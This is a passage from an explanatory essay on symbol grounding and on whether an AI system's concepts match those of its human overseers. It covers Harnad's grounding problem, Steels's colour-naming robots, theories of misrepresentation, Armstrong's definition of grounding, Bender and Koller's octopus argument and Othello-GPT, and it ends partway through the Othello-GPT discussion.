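# Symbol grounding and the matching of human concepts in AI systems more capable than their overseers

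## What it means for a machine's concepts to match human ones

Symbol grounding is the problem of how a word, a token or an internal state of a machine comes to stand for something in the world. AI safety involves a related practical problem. The people who train and check an AI system, its overseers, give instructions and ask questions in human words, and they need some of the system's internal states to mean what those words mean. A system told to keep the fish in a harbour alive will do badly if the internal state it uses for "fish" leaves out eels. If the overseers can look into the harbour themselves, they can notice and correct the error. If the system has information about the harbour that they cannot check, they need some other reason to believe that its concept of fish matches theirs.

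Most discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, concerns values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that shared concepts have to come first. An earlier paper by Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), explains that what people value, or are able to value, depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. They analyze inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from what they do, and show formally how a learner that ignores differences in concepts can infer systematically wrong values. For example, an observer who groups whales with tuna and sees someone eat tuna but refuse whale will conclude that the person's preferences about fish are inconsistent.

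It helps to separate three questions. The first is whether a state of the machine means anything at all. The second is whether it means what a person means by the corresponding word. The third is whether the person's concept implies any answer in cases that no person can judge.

### The vocabulary

A symbol is a word, token or internal state that a system manipulates and that may stand for something. Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Meaning includes more than reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) uses the names "Eric Blair" and "George Orwell" to show how two expressions can present the same thing in different ways. Both names refer to one man, yet a reader can learn something from the sentence "Orwell is Blair". Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, other than a reader's interpretation.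 People have long disagreed about what could provide that connection.

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Not every field requires that the system use the information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term into three levels. At the loosest level, any state that depends statistically on a feature of the world represents that feature, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The next level requires that the information bear on the system's goals, or that it be in a format the system could use. For example, the signal leaving the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but that identity is easy to read off only after much more processing. The strictest level requires that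 the state affect what the system does.

The difference between the levels matters when studying a neural network. A researcher can train a small classifier to detect the concept "fish" from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information in a readable format, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion alongside information and use, but the loosest level does not allow for it. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a brain region that responds to faces. Suppose it responded in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. At the loosest level, the region would represent "face or outlet" and make no error. Its response to an outlet becomes a mistake only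 once someone adds that the region's task is to find other people. Anyone who claims that a machine has misunderstood "fish" must likewise say what the machine's representation is for, since otherwise one can always reply that the machine has correctly understood some other concept.

A concept is a representation that sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that do not. This definition follows the view that concepts are mental representations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the default in cognitive science. Some philosophers hold instead that having the concept of a cat means having certain abilities, such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about cats. Others take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings of words. For most purposes, comparing a machine's concepts with a person's does not require settling this dispute, because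 on each view one can ask which cases the machine and the person pick out and which inferences they draw.

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables that an agent uses to model the world. The undated essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives as examples the atoms and void of ancient physics, quantum mechanics, and the everyday ontology of tables, chairs and people. It notes that one agent may use several ontologies, as humans do. Some variables in a model are latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly and the model infers their values from observations. In a model of a fishery, for example, the number of cod in the bay is a latent variable inferred from the observed catches.

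### Three senses of "match"

A machine's concept can match a human one by applying to exactly the same things. It can also match in its relations to other concepts, so that "fish" connects to "gills", "swims" and "animal" in the machine much as it does in a person. Or it can match in how it guides action, so that the machine and the person do the same sort of thing when the concept applies.

Agreement on cases is the easiest part of a conceptual match to test, but it is only one part. A whaler and an anti-whaling campaigner pick out the same animals as whales, yet they connect "whale" to very different thoughts and act in opposite ways. Machines can also agree on cases while differing just as widely in how they relate concepts internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same picture of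 a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. The researchers trained the other by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to bring its output closer to a target. In the evolved network, units corresponded to sensible parts and symmetries of the image. The trained network had broken the same regularities into disconnected pieces and tangled them together. When the researchers varied the weights, the evolved network was far better at changing one underlying feature of the picture at a time.

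The skull networks demonstrate the point on a toy problem. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves it, again for very small systems. The paper compares two noisy networks of four binary units. In one, every unit reads the other three; the other is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it. With suitable noise levels, the output two steps later agrees with the input about 58 per cent of the time in both networks, whatever the initial state, and no test confined to these inputs and outputs could tell the networks apart. Yet a measure of how far a system's parts work as a whole gives 0.28 bits for the interconnected network and zero for the chain.

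A model's concept can match the human one in its relations to other concepts but not in the cases it covers or the actions it guides. A definition ties a concept to other concepts, so a system that can define a word has reproduced some of these relations, at least in what it writes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven language models, all since overtaken, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly. On yes-or-no questions about whether an example fell under the concept, the models erred on roughly 28 per cent (guessing would give 50). They also failed on 40 per cent of requests to produce an example and 40 per cent of requests to edit one so that it did or did not qualify.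 GPT-4o, one of the seven, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. Newer models may well do better on these tasks, but defining a concept and applying it are still separate abilities.

The standard example of concepts that match in how they guide action but not in the cases they apply to comes from ethics. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a thought experiment by the philosophers Horgan and Timmons about two communities, one on Earth and one on a distant twin planet. In both communities, people choose what they call "good" and resent those who act against it. But on Earth the word tracks something like the greatest net happiness, while on the twin planet it tracks what one could will as a universal law. The two communities therefore apply the word to different acts and connect it to different ideas.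 Horgan and Timmons report a clear intuition that "good" still has the same reference in both. If they are right, the kind of match that matters depends on the word, since hardly anyone would say that a community's word for mushrooms means "fish" just because the community treats mushrooms the way others treat fish. It would also follow that an overseer and a machine can both use "good" to guide their actions and still disagree about which outcomes are good.

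### Judged cases and translators

For most of what overseers want to ask, the match in cases is where the difficulty shows first, and a little notation makes it precise. Write *h* for the overseer's concept. It gives a yes or a no only in the judged cases, those in which the overseer can reliably say whether the concept applies. All other cases are unjudged, and there *h* has no value. When the system encounters a case *x*, it is in some internal state *z*. A translator *t* is a function that takes such a state and returns an answer in human terms. What the overseer can demand of it is

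$$t(z) = h(x) \quad \text{for every judged case } x.$$

Suppose an overseer has judged that cod, herring, tuna, salmon and shark are fish and that crab, squid and seal are not, but has not yet judged whale or dolphin. Two rules fit all eight judgments. One is roughly a zoologist's rule, that a fish is an animal with a backbone and gills. The other is closer to an older popular use, and counts as a fish any animal with a backbone that spends its whole life in the water.

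| Animal | Overseer's answer | Backbone and gills | Backbone, always in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | yes | yes | yes |
| Herring | yes | yes | yes |
| Tuna | yes | yes | yes |
| Salmon | yes | yes | yes |
| Shark | yes | yes | yes |
| Crab | no | no | no |
| Squid | no | no | no |
| Seal | no | no | no |
| Whale | unjudged | no | yes |
| Dolphin | unjudged | no | yes |

A translator satisfies the demand perfectly whether its rule is having gills or living in water. Two odder rules also satisfy it, one that includes the whale but not the dolphin and one that does the reverse. Two unjudged cases can be answered in four ways, and *n* cases in 2ⁿ. Most of the resulting rules are contrived, and a preference for simple rules would discard them, but it would not obviously settle the choice between gills and living in water.

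This rarely causes trouble among people, and Mancoridis and colleagues offer an explanation. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible instance as valid or invalid, much like *h* but defined for every instance. People misunderstand a concept in only a few structured ways, so there is a small set of test items, which the researchers call a keystone, that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation. If the only mistakes people ever made about "fish" were to include crabs, squid or seals, three questions would be enough to test a person. The same test works for a machine if its possible misreadings are the same as the human ones. If they differ, a machine could classify all eight animals correctly and still have a reading of "fish" that no person would think of, and that the examiner would not have thought to test for.

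### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose the overseer has always used gills to decide what counts as a fish, but does not know how whales breathe. She cannot say whether a whale is a fish. Her concept still excludes whales, because they breathe with lungs, so the translator that outputs "no" is correct. Her eight answers do not reveal this, which is an example of underdetermination, where several translators fit the available evidence, though one may be correct.

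Now suppose she learned the word from the eight animals and never had to choose between gills and living in water as the rule for using it. Even if someone tells her everything about whales, she still cannot decide whether the word applies to them, because no fact about her habits, training or purposes favours one rule over the other. This is indeterminacy, meaning that no fact settles which translator is correct. The table above is the same in both situations, so an engineer who has only the table cannot tell them apart.

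The distinction comes from the philosophy of W. V. O. Quine, and *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* states it carefully. Two accounts can contradict each other and still fit all the same possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if there is no such fact. Eight answers fall far short of all possible evidence, so much of the underdetermination an overseer faces is milder, and further questions or a look at a whale's anatomy would remove it. Quine held that rival theories in natural science are merely underdetermined, while rival accounts of what a language's predicates denote are indeterminate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that nothing objective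 in the world can decide which translation is right.

A critic of that conclusion can ask why only facts about behaviour should determine what a word denotes, when there are also facts about the speaker's nervous system and about the causal relations between words and the things people apply them to. If these facts can also fix what a word denotes, some cases that look indeterminate from a list of answers are only underdetermined, meaning that the word has a definite denotation but the answers are not enough to identify it.

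In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. The case was Maurice v. Judd, which Phillips retells in *Cetacean semantics*. A state law required the inspection of "fish oils", and Judd, a merchant, had bought three uninspected kegs of sperm whale oil. He argued that the law did not cover them. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified "that a whale is no more a fish than a man", but the jury found against Judd. Common usage at the time still counted whales as fish, although the new zoological usage did not. Oil merchants, whatever they thought about whales, never sold whale oil as fish oil.

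Phillips holds that the jury had to decide which usage of "fish" the legislators intended, not whether whales are fish, and he treats that as a question with an answer. He reads the case as one of underdetermination, in which the missing fact is the legislators' intention. But they may not have had any intention about whales. Fraud in the fish-liver oil trade had prompted the law, and people who draft a rule with one abuse in mind may have no view on similar cases. If the drafters had no view on whales, there was no intention for the jury to find. Legislators soon removed the doubt for future cases by passing a new statute that exempted whale oil.

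The philosopher Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that zoology cannot settle whether whales are fish. He doubts that "fish" is a scientific term. Its supposedly scientific definition, a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, covers three classes of animals that biologists have little reason to group together, and it does not fit some tuna, which keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the surrounding water. Dupré thinks the answer depends on how competent speakers use the word, so whales were fish when people called them fish and stopped being fish once nearly all educated speakers refused to call them that. On this view, the question has a definite answer at each date, but the answer can change without any change in the whales. A translator trained on the judgements of 1800 could therefore match its overseers' concept of a fish but not the concept their great-grandchildren use.

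### How a system can exceed its overseer

In the ten-animal example, the overseers could, with some effort, study a whale. The harder cases arise when the system is more capable than its overseers, which can happen in different ways. For example, the system may draw finer distinctions, separating herring stocks that spawn in different places when the overseer sees only herring. A translator can easily handle this by mapping several internal states to one human answer, as long as no human concept depends on a difference between states that the overseer cannot tell apart.

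A system may also apply a concept to more cases than people can. Chess engines rate positions that no grandmaster can assess unaided. The rules of chess determine whether such a position is won, lost or drawn under best play, so a correct answer exists even when people cannot work it out. Few everyday concepts have rules complete enough to settle every case.

Or the system may model the world in different variables. It might predict the state of a sea from flows of energy and nutrients, with no variable for an individual animal. A translator for "fish" would then have to build the concept from quantities that don't represent animals, and the eight judged cases might allow many ways to do it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to expect such divergence. Reality can be divided into concepts in many ways, human concepts reflect human needs, and a system built to predict well may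 find more useful abstractions than ours. According to the essay, concepts of perceptible things such as dogs and chairs are likely to drift little, because even a better classifier may have no better features to use than the ones people use. Far more drift is likely in the theoretical concepts of physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing old concepts with new ones. This is armchair conjecture, but it is a plausible account of where translation would be harder. Some philosophers and engineers go further and argue that, far enough from the judged cases, "correct translation" is not well defined.

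## How symbols acquire meaning

A printed word means something because readers know how to interpret it. Words that a computer rearranges according to rules could likewise have meaning only for the computer's users. The psychologist Harnad (1990) gave the standard statement of this worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, where he asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself and does not depend on an outside interpreter.

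Harnad criticized the theory, then popular in AI and cognitive psychology, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. On this theory, the symbols have arbitrary shapes, explicit rules combine them by shape alone, and the system as a whole can be interpreted consistently. Harnad used "symbol" only in this narrow sense, which excludes the activations inside a neural network and the workings of a thermostat. A thermostat behaves as though it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no statement of that rule with parts that could be used in other rules.

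### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad drew on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself carrying out a computer's program by hand. He receives strings of Chinese characters, follows instructions that mention only their shapes, and returns other strings. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of them. The computer does only what he does, so Searle concludes that it does not understand Chinese either.

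This argument has a well-known gap, which Müller (2015) also points out in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* Even if the man who shuffles the characters understands nothing, it does not follow that the whole system of man, instructions and inputs understands nothing. Müller thinks the thought experiment still stands as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. Harnad's problem is narrower. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Searle was concerned with whether machines understand, while Harnad wanted to know how their symbols could mean anything, whether or not the machines understand. He was also more hopeful than Searle that the problem could be solved.

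Harnad illustrates the symbol grounding problem with someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of unknown characters leads only to more unknown characters. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in similar conditions by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. In Harnad's second version, the learner knows no language at all, and the dictionary is the only source of information. He considers this version impossible, and adds in a footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help. In his view, a purely symbolic model of the mind faces this second task.

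Defenders of symbolic AI usually replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way", for instance by attaching cameras. Harnad thought this passed over the difficulty, because finding the horses in camera data is a large part of what a theory of the mind has to explain and can't be left to a peripheral device.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's remedy starts from two human abilities. People can discriminate, which means judging whether two things look the same and how much they differ. They can also identify, which means giving one name to every member of a category. Someone can discriminate between two animals without knowing what either is, so he proposes a separate kind of internal representation for each ability.

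Discrimination needs iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. To compare two horses, the system lays one icon over the other and registers the mismatch.

Icons are of little use for identification, because there are too many of them and they shade into one another. A mule's icon may be more similar to one horse's icon than two horses' icons are to each other. Identification therefore needs categorical representations, which are icons filtered down to the features that reliably separate members of a category from things people might confuse with them. Evolution may have provided a few of these filters, but people must learn most of them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them. It would receive icons with feedback about their correct names and adjust its weights until it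 named them reliably.

At this stage the system still has no meaningful symbols, according to Harnad. An icon no more means a horse than a photograph does, and a name that the system produces whenever a horse appears is only a label. Meaning requires that the system combine names into statements about what belongs to what. Suppose it has learned from experience to identify horses and stripes. It can then form a new symbol:

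$$\text{"zebra"} = \text{"horse"} \;\&\; \text{"stripes"}$$

The new symbol, "zebra", inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Someone who knew horses and stripes but had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description. Harnad thought that a language could grow this way from a modest number of directly grounded names and a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

He proposed two tests of whether the result has meaning of its own. The formal test is whether it is a symbol system in his strict sense, and the behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He conceded that a system could pass both and still lack subjective meaning, the kind a person experiences, but he thought nobody could hope for better evidence.

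One objection is that many categories, such as Wittgenstein's example of games, have no features common to all their members. Harnad answered that sensory categories must have such features, because people sort things into them successfully, and that more abstract categories may be built out of symbols and need no sensory features of their own. This answer is reasonable for a concept like "horse", but for more abstract concepts, which overseers often care about most, it depends heavily on how those concepts decompose into simpler ones.

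### Meaning without a designer's help

Another objection is that Harnad's system gets its categories from the people who train it. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and rejected them all for similar reasons. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", a designer may not install any meanings in the agent in advance, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them later. The agent may have sensors, memory, learning algorithms and any other resources, as long as none of them already carries meaning.

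Taddeo and Floridi test Harnad's model on an imaginary robot, PERC, which watches the world through a camera and has to form a category such as "quadruped animal". If its neural network learns from labelled examples, the category comes from whoever chose the labels. If it learns without labels, its designers must still give it biases and feature detectors, and someone outside must check whether the groups it finds make sense. Artificial evolution also depends on people, because a programmer writes the formula that determines which agents survive. Taddeo and Floridi do not deny that such machines can work, but they argue that the machines have not produced the meanings themselves.

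Müller doubts that anything could satisfy the condition. A symbol has a meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, and he argues that this requires an agent with goals. But Taddeo and Floridi hold that goals supplied by a designer breach the condition. In Floridi's own proposal, the internal states of a simple wall-following device correlate with its actions and serve as its first meanings. Müller replies that if the device is trying to do something, it has a goal and breaches the condition. Otherwise, he says, it is no different from a sunflower turning towards the sun, and Floridi ascribes no meaning to the sunflower.

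People arguably fail the condition too, since they inherit biases in perception and learn most words from others who already know them. An overseer also has no reason to want a machine to meet it. If she is training a machine to protect fish, she would be glad for it to get its concept of a fish from her, but she would worry that the concept it learned from her examples might still differ from her own.

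### Robots that invent colour words

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, the roboticist Steels (2008) accepted much of the complaint about designers and claimed to have answered it by experiment. For him, a symbol is grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier, for deciding whether its concept applies to an object. By that standard, engineers had grounded symbols by the early 1970s, when the robot Shakey could obey a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid. But Shakey's programmers had decided what "big" and "pyramid" should refer to. Later robots learned such methods from examples, but people still chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels wanted robots to create both the categories and the words themselves.

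In his colour guessing game, two robots look at a table with several colour samples on it. One of them, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a category that fits only that sample. Each category is a region around a typical colour. If no category separates the sample from the rest, the speaker creates one. It then says its word for the category, or makes up a word such as "wabado" if it has none. The hearer applies the category it associates with that word and points to a sample.

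If the hearer points to the right sample, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If it points to the wrong one, they weaken the link they used. A hearer that did not know the word uses the feedback to guess its meaning. In a population of 20 agents, successful words were used more often, which made them more successful. The agents started with no words or colour categories, but they settled on a shared vocabulary and came to succeed in almost every game. Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem was solved.

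Taddeo and Floridi had already rejected a related guessing game, arguing that it shows how robots come to share meanings they already have. They remark that adding more learners does not make the Chinese dictionary easier to understand. This objection seems less damaging to the colour experiment, in which the categories form from camera data during play. Müller's objection is harder to answer. He asks to whom the robots' "success" is a success, since the experimenters decided what would count as winning and programmed the robots accordingly. He adds that a model of lactation does not produce milk, so a model of communication need not produce meaning.

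After Steels's announcement, *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) still found that none of the proposed solutions really explained how a symbol comes to be about something. Müller suggests that people are working on two problems. The easy one is to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in a machine, and the hard one is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding. Steels's robots are progress on the easy problem, which is also the one that matters to an overseer who needs correct answers about a harbour.

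The most useful result for that overseer is that the robots' colour categories became more alike as they played, but never identical. Steels also reports that agents that only practise telling colours apart, and never communicate, learn to do it well but develop categories that vary much more from one agent to the next. These categories are grounded in Steels's sense, because each agent's camera ties them to real colours, yet they do not match those of other agents. Even agents that communicate need to agree only closely enough for the samples on the table. Two of them could succeed in every game while drawing the line between green and blue in slightly different places, as long as no sample fell between the lines.

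### Causes, functions and mistakes

Müller's demand for a right and a wrong way to use a symbol raises the older philosophical question of what makes a use mistaken. Harnad's feature detectors do not answer it. He takes up an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people use "gold" for a shiny yellow metal, then discover fool's gold, which looks the same, and have to find new features to tell the two apart. Harnad holds that "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out, even if every sample so far had been fool's gold. Their detector would then have been wrong every time, so something else must settle what the word refers to.

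Causal theories explain a symbol's meaning by what causes it. In the simplest version, a state means whatever reliably causes it, so a state that horses cause means "horse". But a cow on a dark night can cause the same state. The state would then mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and taking the cow for a horse would not count as a mistake, as with the brain region for "face or outlet". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

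Fred Dretske proposed in the early 1980s that only the causes at work during a learning period determine a symbol's meaning. If a teacher makes sure that a pupil learns "horse" from horses, and a cow later triggers the word, the pupil has made a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have triggered the word during the lessons if one had been there, so the lessons do not show that the word excludes such cows. Similarly, the cases an overseer has judged do not show that an AI's concept excludes other things that would have triggered it if they had been among those cases.

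Fodor's alternative relies on how one causal link depends on another. Cows on dark nights cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped causing these thoughts, cows would stop too, but cows could stop without any effect on horses. The thought therefore means "horse" even when a cow causes it, so the theory allows for error without needing a teacher. Critics reply that it doesn't explain why one causal link should depend on the other. It is also hard to find out in practice what would happen if a link were missing.

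Selection-based theories, developed by Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others, begin with biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function. According to these theories, the meaning of an internal state likewise depends on the job selection preserved it for, and the state is in error when it occurs without the thing that job requires. Learning can take the place of natural selection, since it too preserves some states because of their effects.

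On such a theory, meaning depends on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk as he does, but nothing selected its internal states for any function, so the theory implies that they have no meaning. Many people find this hard to accept, though some of the theory's defenders do. Trained machines, unlike the copy, have a history of the required sort, and Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to such causal and historical relations when they argue that some language models have grounded states.

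### An encyclopaedia in an unreadable script

All these accounts try to explain what gives an agent's symbols their meaning. In AI safety, Stuart Armstrong's *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020) starts from the position of someone who wants to use another agent's symbols. Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, and a short text in both Linear A and English that is enough to work out the translation. The encyclopaedia contains far more information than the short text, but is almost useless without it.

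Armstrong compares the encyclopaedia with a random text that contains the same quantity of information in the technical sense. A key that turned the random text into a description of the world could not be short, because it would have to contain practically all the knowledge itself. A short key works for the encyclopaedia because the writer's symbols were connected to the same world as the reader's, so the key only has to translate between two vocabularies that are already grounded. Patterns in the text also give some evidence about meaning. Armstrong's example is Quine's invented word "gavagai", which more likely means a rabbit than a cooked meal if fur is nearly always present when the word applies.

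He then defines when one agent, B, should count a symbol of another agent, A, as perfectly grounded. Let *f*<sub>A</sub> be a feature in A's model of the world, such as the number of people in a room. B cannot observe this feature directly and has to work with an interpretation of it, written *f*\*<sub>BA</sub>. For B, A's feature is perfectly grounded if B has some feature of its own, *f*<sub>B</sub>, such that for every history *h*<sub>B</sub>

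$$Q_B(f^{*}_{BA}=n \mid h_B, g_B) \;=\; Q_B(f_B=n \mid h_B, g_B).$$

Here *Q*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B assigns, *n* is a possible value of the feature, *h*<sub>B</sub> is the record of B's inputs and outputs, and *g*<sub>B</sub> is the grounding that connects this record to B's own features. In words, whatever B has experienced, B's estimate of A's feature is the same as B's estimate of its own feature.

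Armstrong considers this far too strong, because B would have to trust A's estimate over its own in every situation. Suppose both features stand for the number of people in the same room. If A is inside and B is outside, B should adopt A's count. But if B is inside and sees three people, while A is outside and last saw ten go in, B's count is three and it expects A's to be ten. The definition then fails, even though both agents mean the same thing and differ only in what they know. Armstrong concludes that in practice B has to work out what A's symbols are grounded as and in which contexts, allowing for things that might mislead A, such as a lifelike robot in a badly lit room.

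An overseer who always knows less than her system could satisfy the definition by deferring to it every time, so satisfying the definition would not show that she understood the system. Both sides of the equation describe B's beliefs, not A's actual internal states. Armstrong gives the example of an agent A that feels fear and disgust together whenever it is cold, and at no other time. A has separate symbols for fear and disgust, but B treats the combination as a single feature, "cold", and uses it to predict the temperature correctly. B therefore finds that A's "cold" is well grounded, even though A has no such feature. B's predictions would go wrong the first time something warm both frightened and disgusted A.

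People are partly protected from such errors about each other. Armstrong points out that they have some insight into one another's minds and form many of their concepts with the words they use to communicate, so their meanings converge, at least in ordinary situations.

### The frog's fly detector

In Armstrong's example, B's description of A is false. Philosophers know how a frog's visual mechanism works but still disagree about what it represents. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond strongly when a small dark object moves through their part of the visual field. The frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are often flies. It also snaps at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it.

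The frog's detector is grounded by causal and selection-based standards, since flies regularly set it off and it persisted through evolution because it helped frogs eat. Millikan holds that the signal is useful to the frog only when food is in front of it, so it means something like "frog food", which in the pond is flies. Neander bases the meaning on what the visual system can detect, which is a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore misperceived it on Millikan's view, while on Neander's it has perceived the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food.

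Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which of the two descriptions is correct. Where nearly all small dark moving things were flies, a frog that snapped at either would have caught the same meals. Daniel Dennett went further and denied that any deeper fact makes one description correct. In the terms used for whales and fish, Millikan and Neander think the evidence at most leaves the meaning underdetermined, while Dennett thinks the meaning is indeterminate.

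People can agree about how a frog's signal is connected to the world and still disagree about what it means, so grounding alone does not ensure that the signal matches a human concept. If someone translated the signal as "fly", the resulting reports would be mostly true beside a pond but false in a laboratory where the frog was responding to pellets.

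## Whether networks trained on text and images have grounded concepts

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of human writing. It cannot see or touch a frog, so everything it learns about frogs comes from sentences. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that this kind of training cannot give a system's words any meaning, and illustrated the argument with a story about an octopus.

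### The octopus on the telegraph line

In one thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages in English through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways using only those patterns. The octopus does not know that the word "coconut" is connected to coconuts, and any meaning the castaways find in its replies comes from their own interpretation.

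The octopus story depends on a distinction between form and meaning, which Rhee (2026) summarises in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus and the language model receive only form.

Bender and Koller also expected the castaways to detect the octopus, for example when one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. That expectation now looks wrong, because language models often answer such questions plausibly, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. But this doesn't refute the claim about meaning. If good replies can come from patterns alone, they are no evidence that the signals mean anything to the octopus, and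 a different test is needed.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for networks that compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so its vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols of older AI programs. But the vectors still seem to connect only to other vectors, much as Harnad's Chinese dictionary defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words.

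People use the word "grounding" for several different relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the system's own images, sounds or movements |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other speaker in a conversation takes the word to mean |
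| Epistemic | stored facts about dogs, for instance in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because every other kind connects one representation to another. Harnad's own remedy was sensorimotor grounding, which tied names to filtered copies of sensory patterns. But we would still need to explain what makes a stored picture a picture of dogs, just as we need to explain what makes the word "dog" refer to them. If the picture is of dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance connects the system to the world, not the link from word to picture. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. A model that has learned those inferences may have the word's full meaning.

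This argument is about whether a state means anything at all. Whether it means what a person means is closer to a question of communicative grounding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that two speakers can connect the same word to the world in different ways. A language model could have referential grounding and still have a concept of fish that leaves out eels.

### How training could supply reference

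According to the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The first condition is fairly easy for a language model to meet, because people write about the world and patterns in their writing carry information about it. A model is connected to uranium through other people's sentences, but so are most people, and nobody doubts that they can talk about uranium.

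The function requirement is harder to meet because training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and its predictions are judged only against text. A model that continues "the moon is made of" with "cheese" has succeeded if the original text said "cheese".

Chatbot developers usually add another training stage called preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of responses and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare responses only for accuracy. Training then preserves internal states because they carry information about the world, and on a selection-based theory this gives them the function of carrying it. The model can still make mistakes, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump. The octopus could acquire such functions too, if the castaways consistently answered only the messages that turned out to be true and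 it adjusted its habits accordingly.

The philosopher Grindrod objects that preference tuning contributes little to what makes these models impressive, so it would be odd if meaning depended on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressiveness are separate. Simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

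That reply seems right, but the argument has a weakness that matters more to an overseer. Judges reward the responses they believe to be accurate. When the judges are right, a state that tracks the facts earns the same reward as one that tracks the judges' beliefs, so training cannot separate the two. The same problem arose over whether the frog's detector represents "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly what a state represents once theories of meaning are treated as scientific explanations. That may be a fair answer to someone who doubts that the state means anything, but it doesn't help an overseer predict what the model will report in a case the judges would get wrong.

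They also argue, in what they call a more controversial claim, that predicting text can sometimes be enough for grounding without preference tuning. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that represents the latent variables behind the descriptions can predict more efficiently than one that memorises sentences.

The main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only on move records from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the encoding of a square from the opponent's piece to the current player's, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, so the network was using this information.

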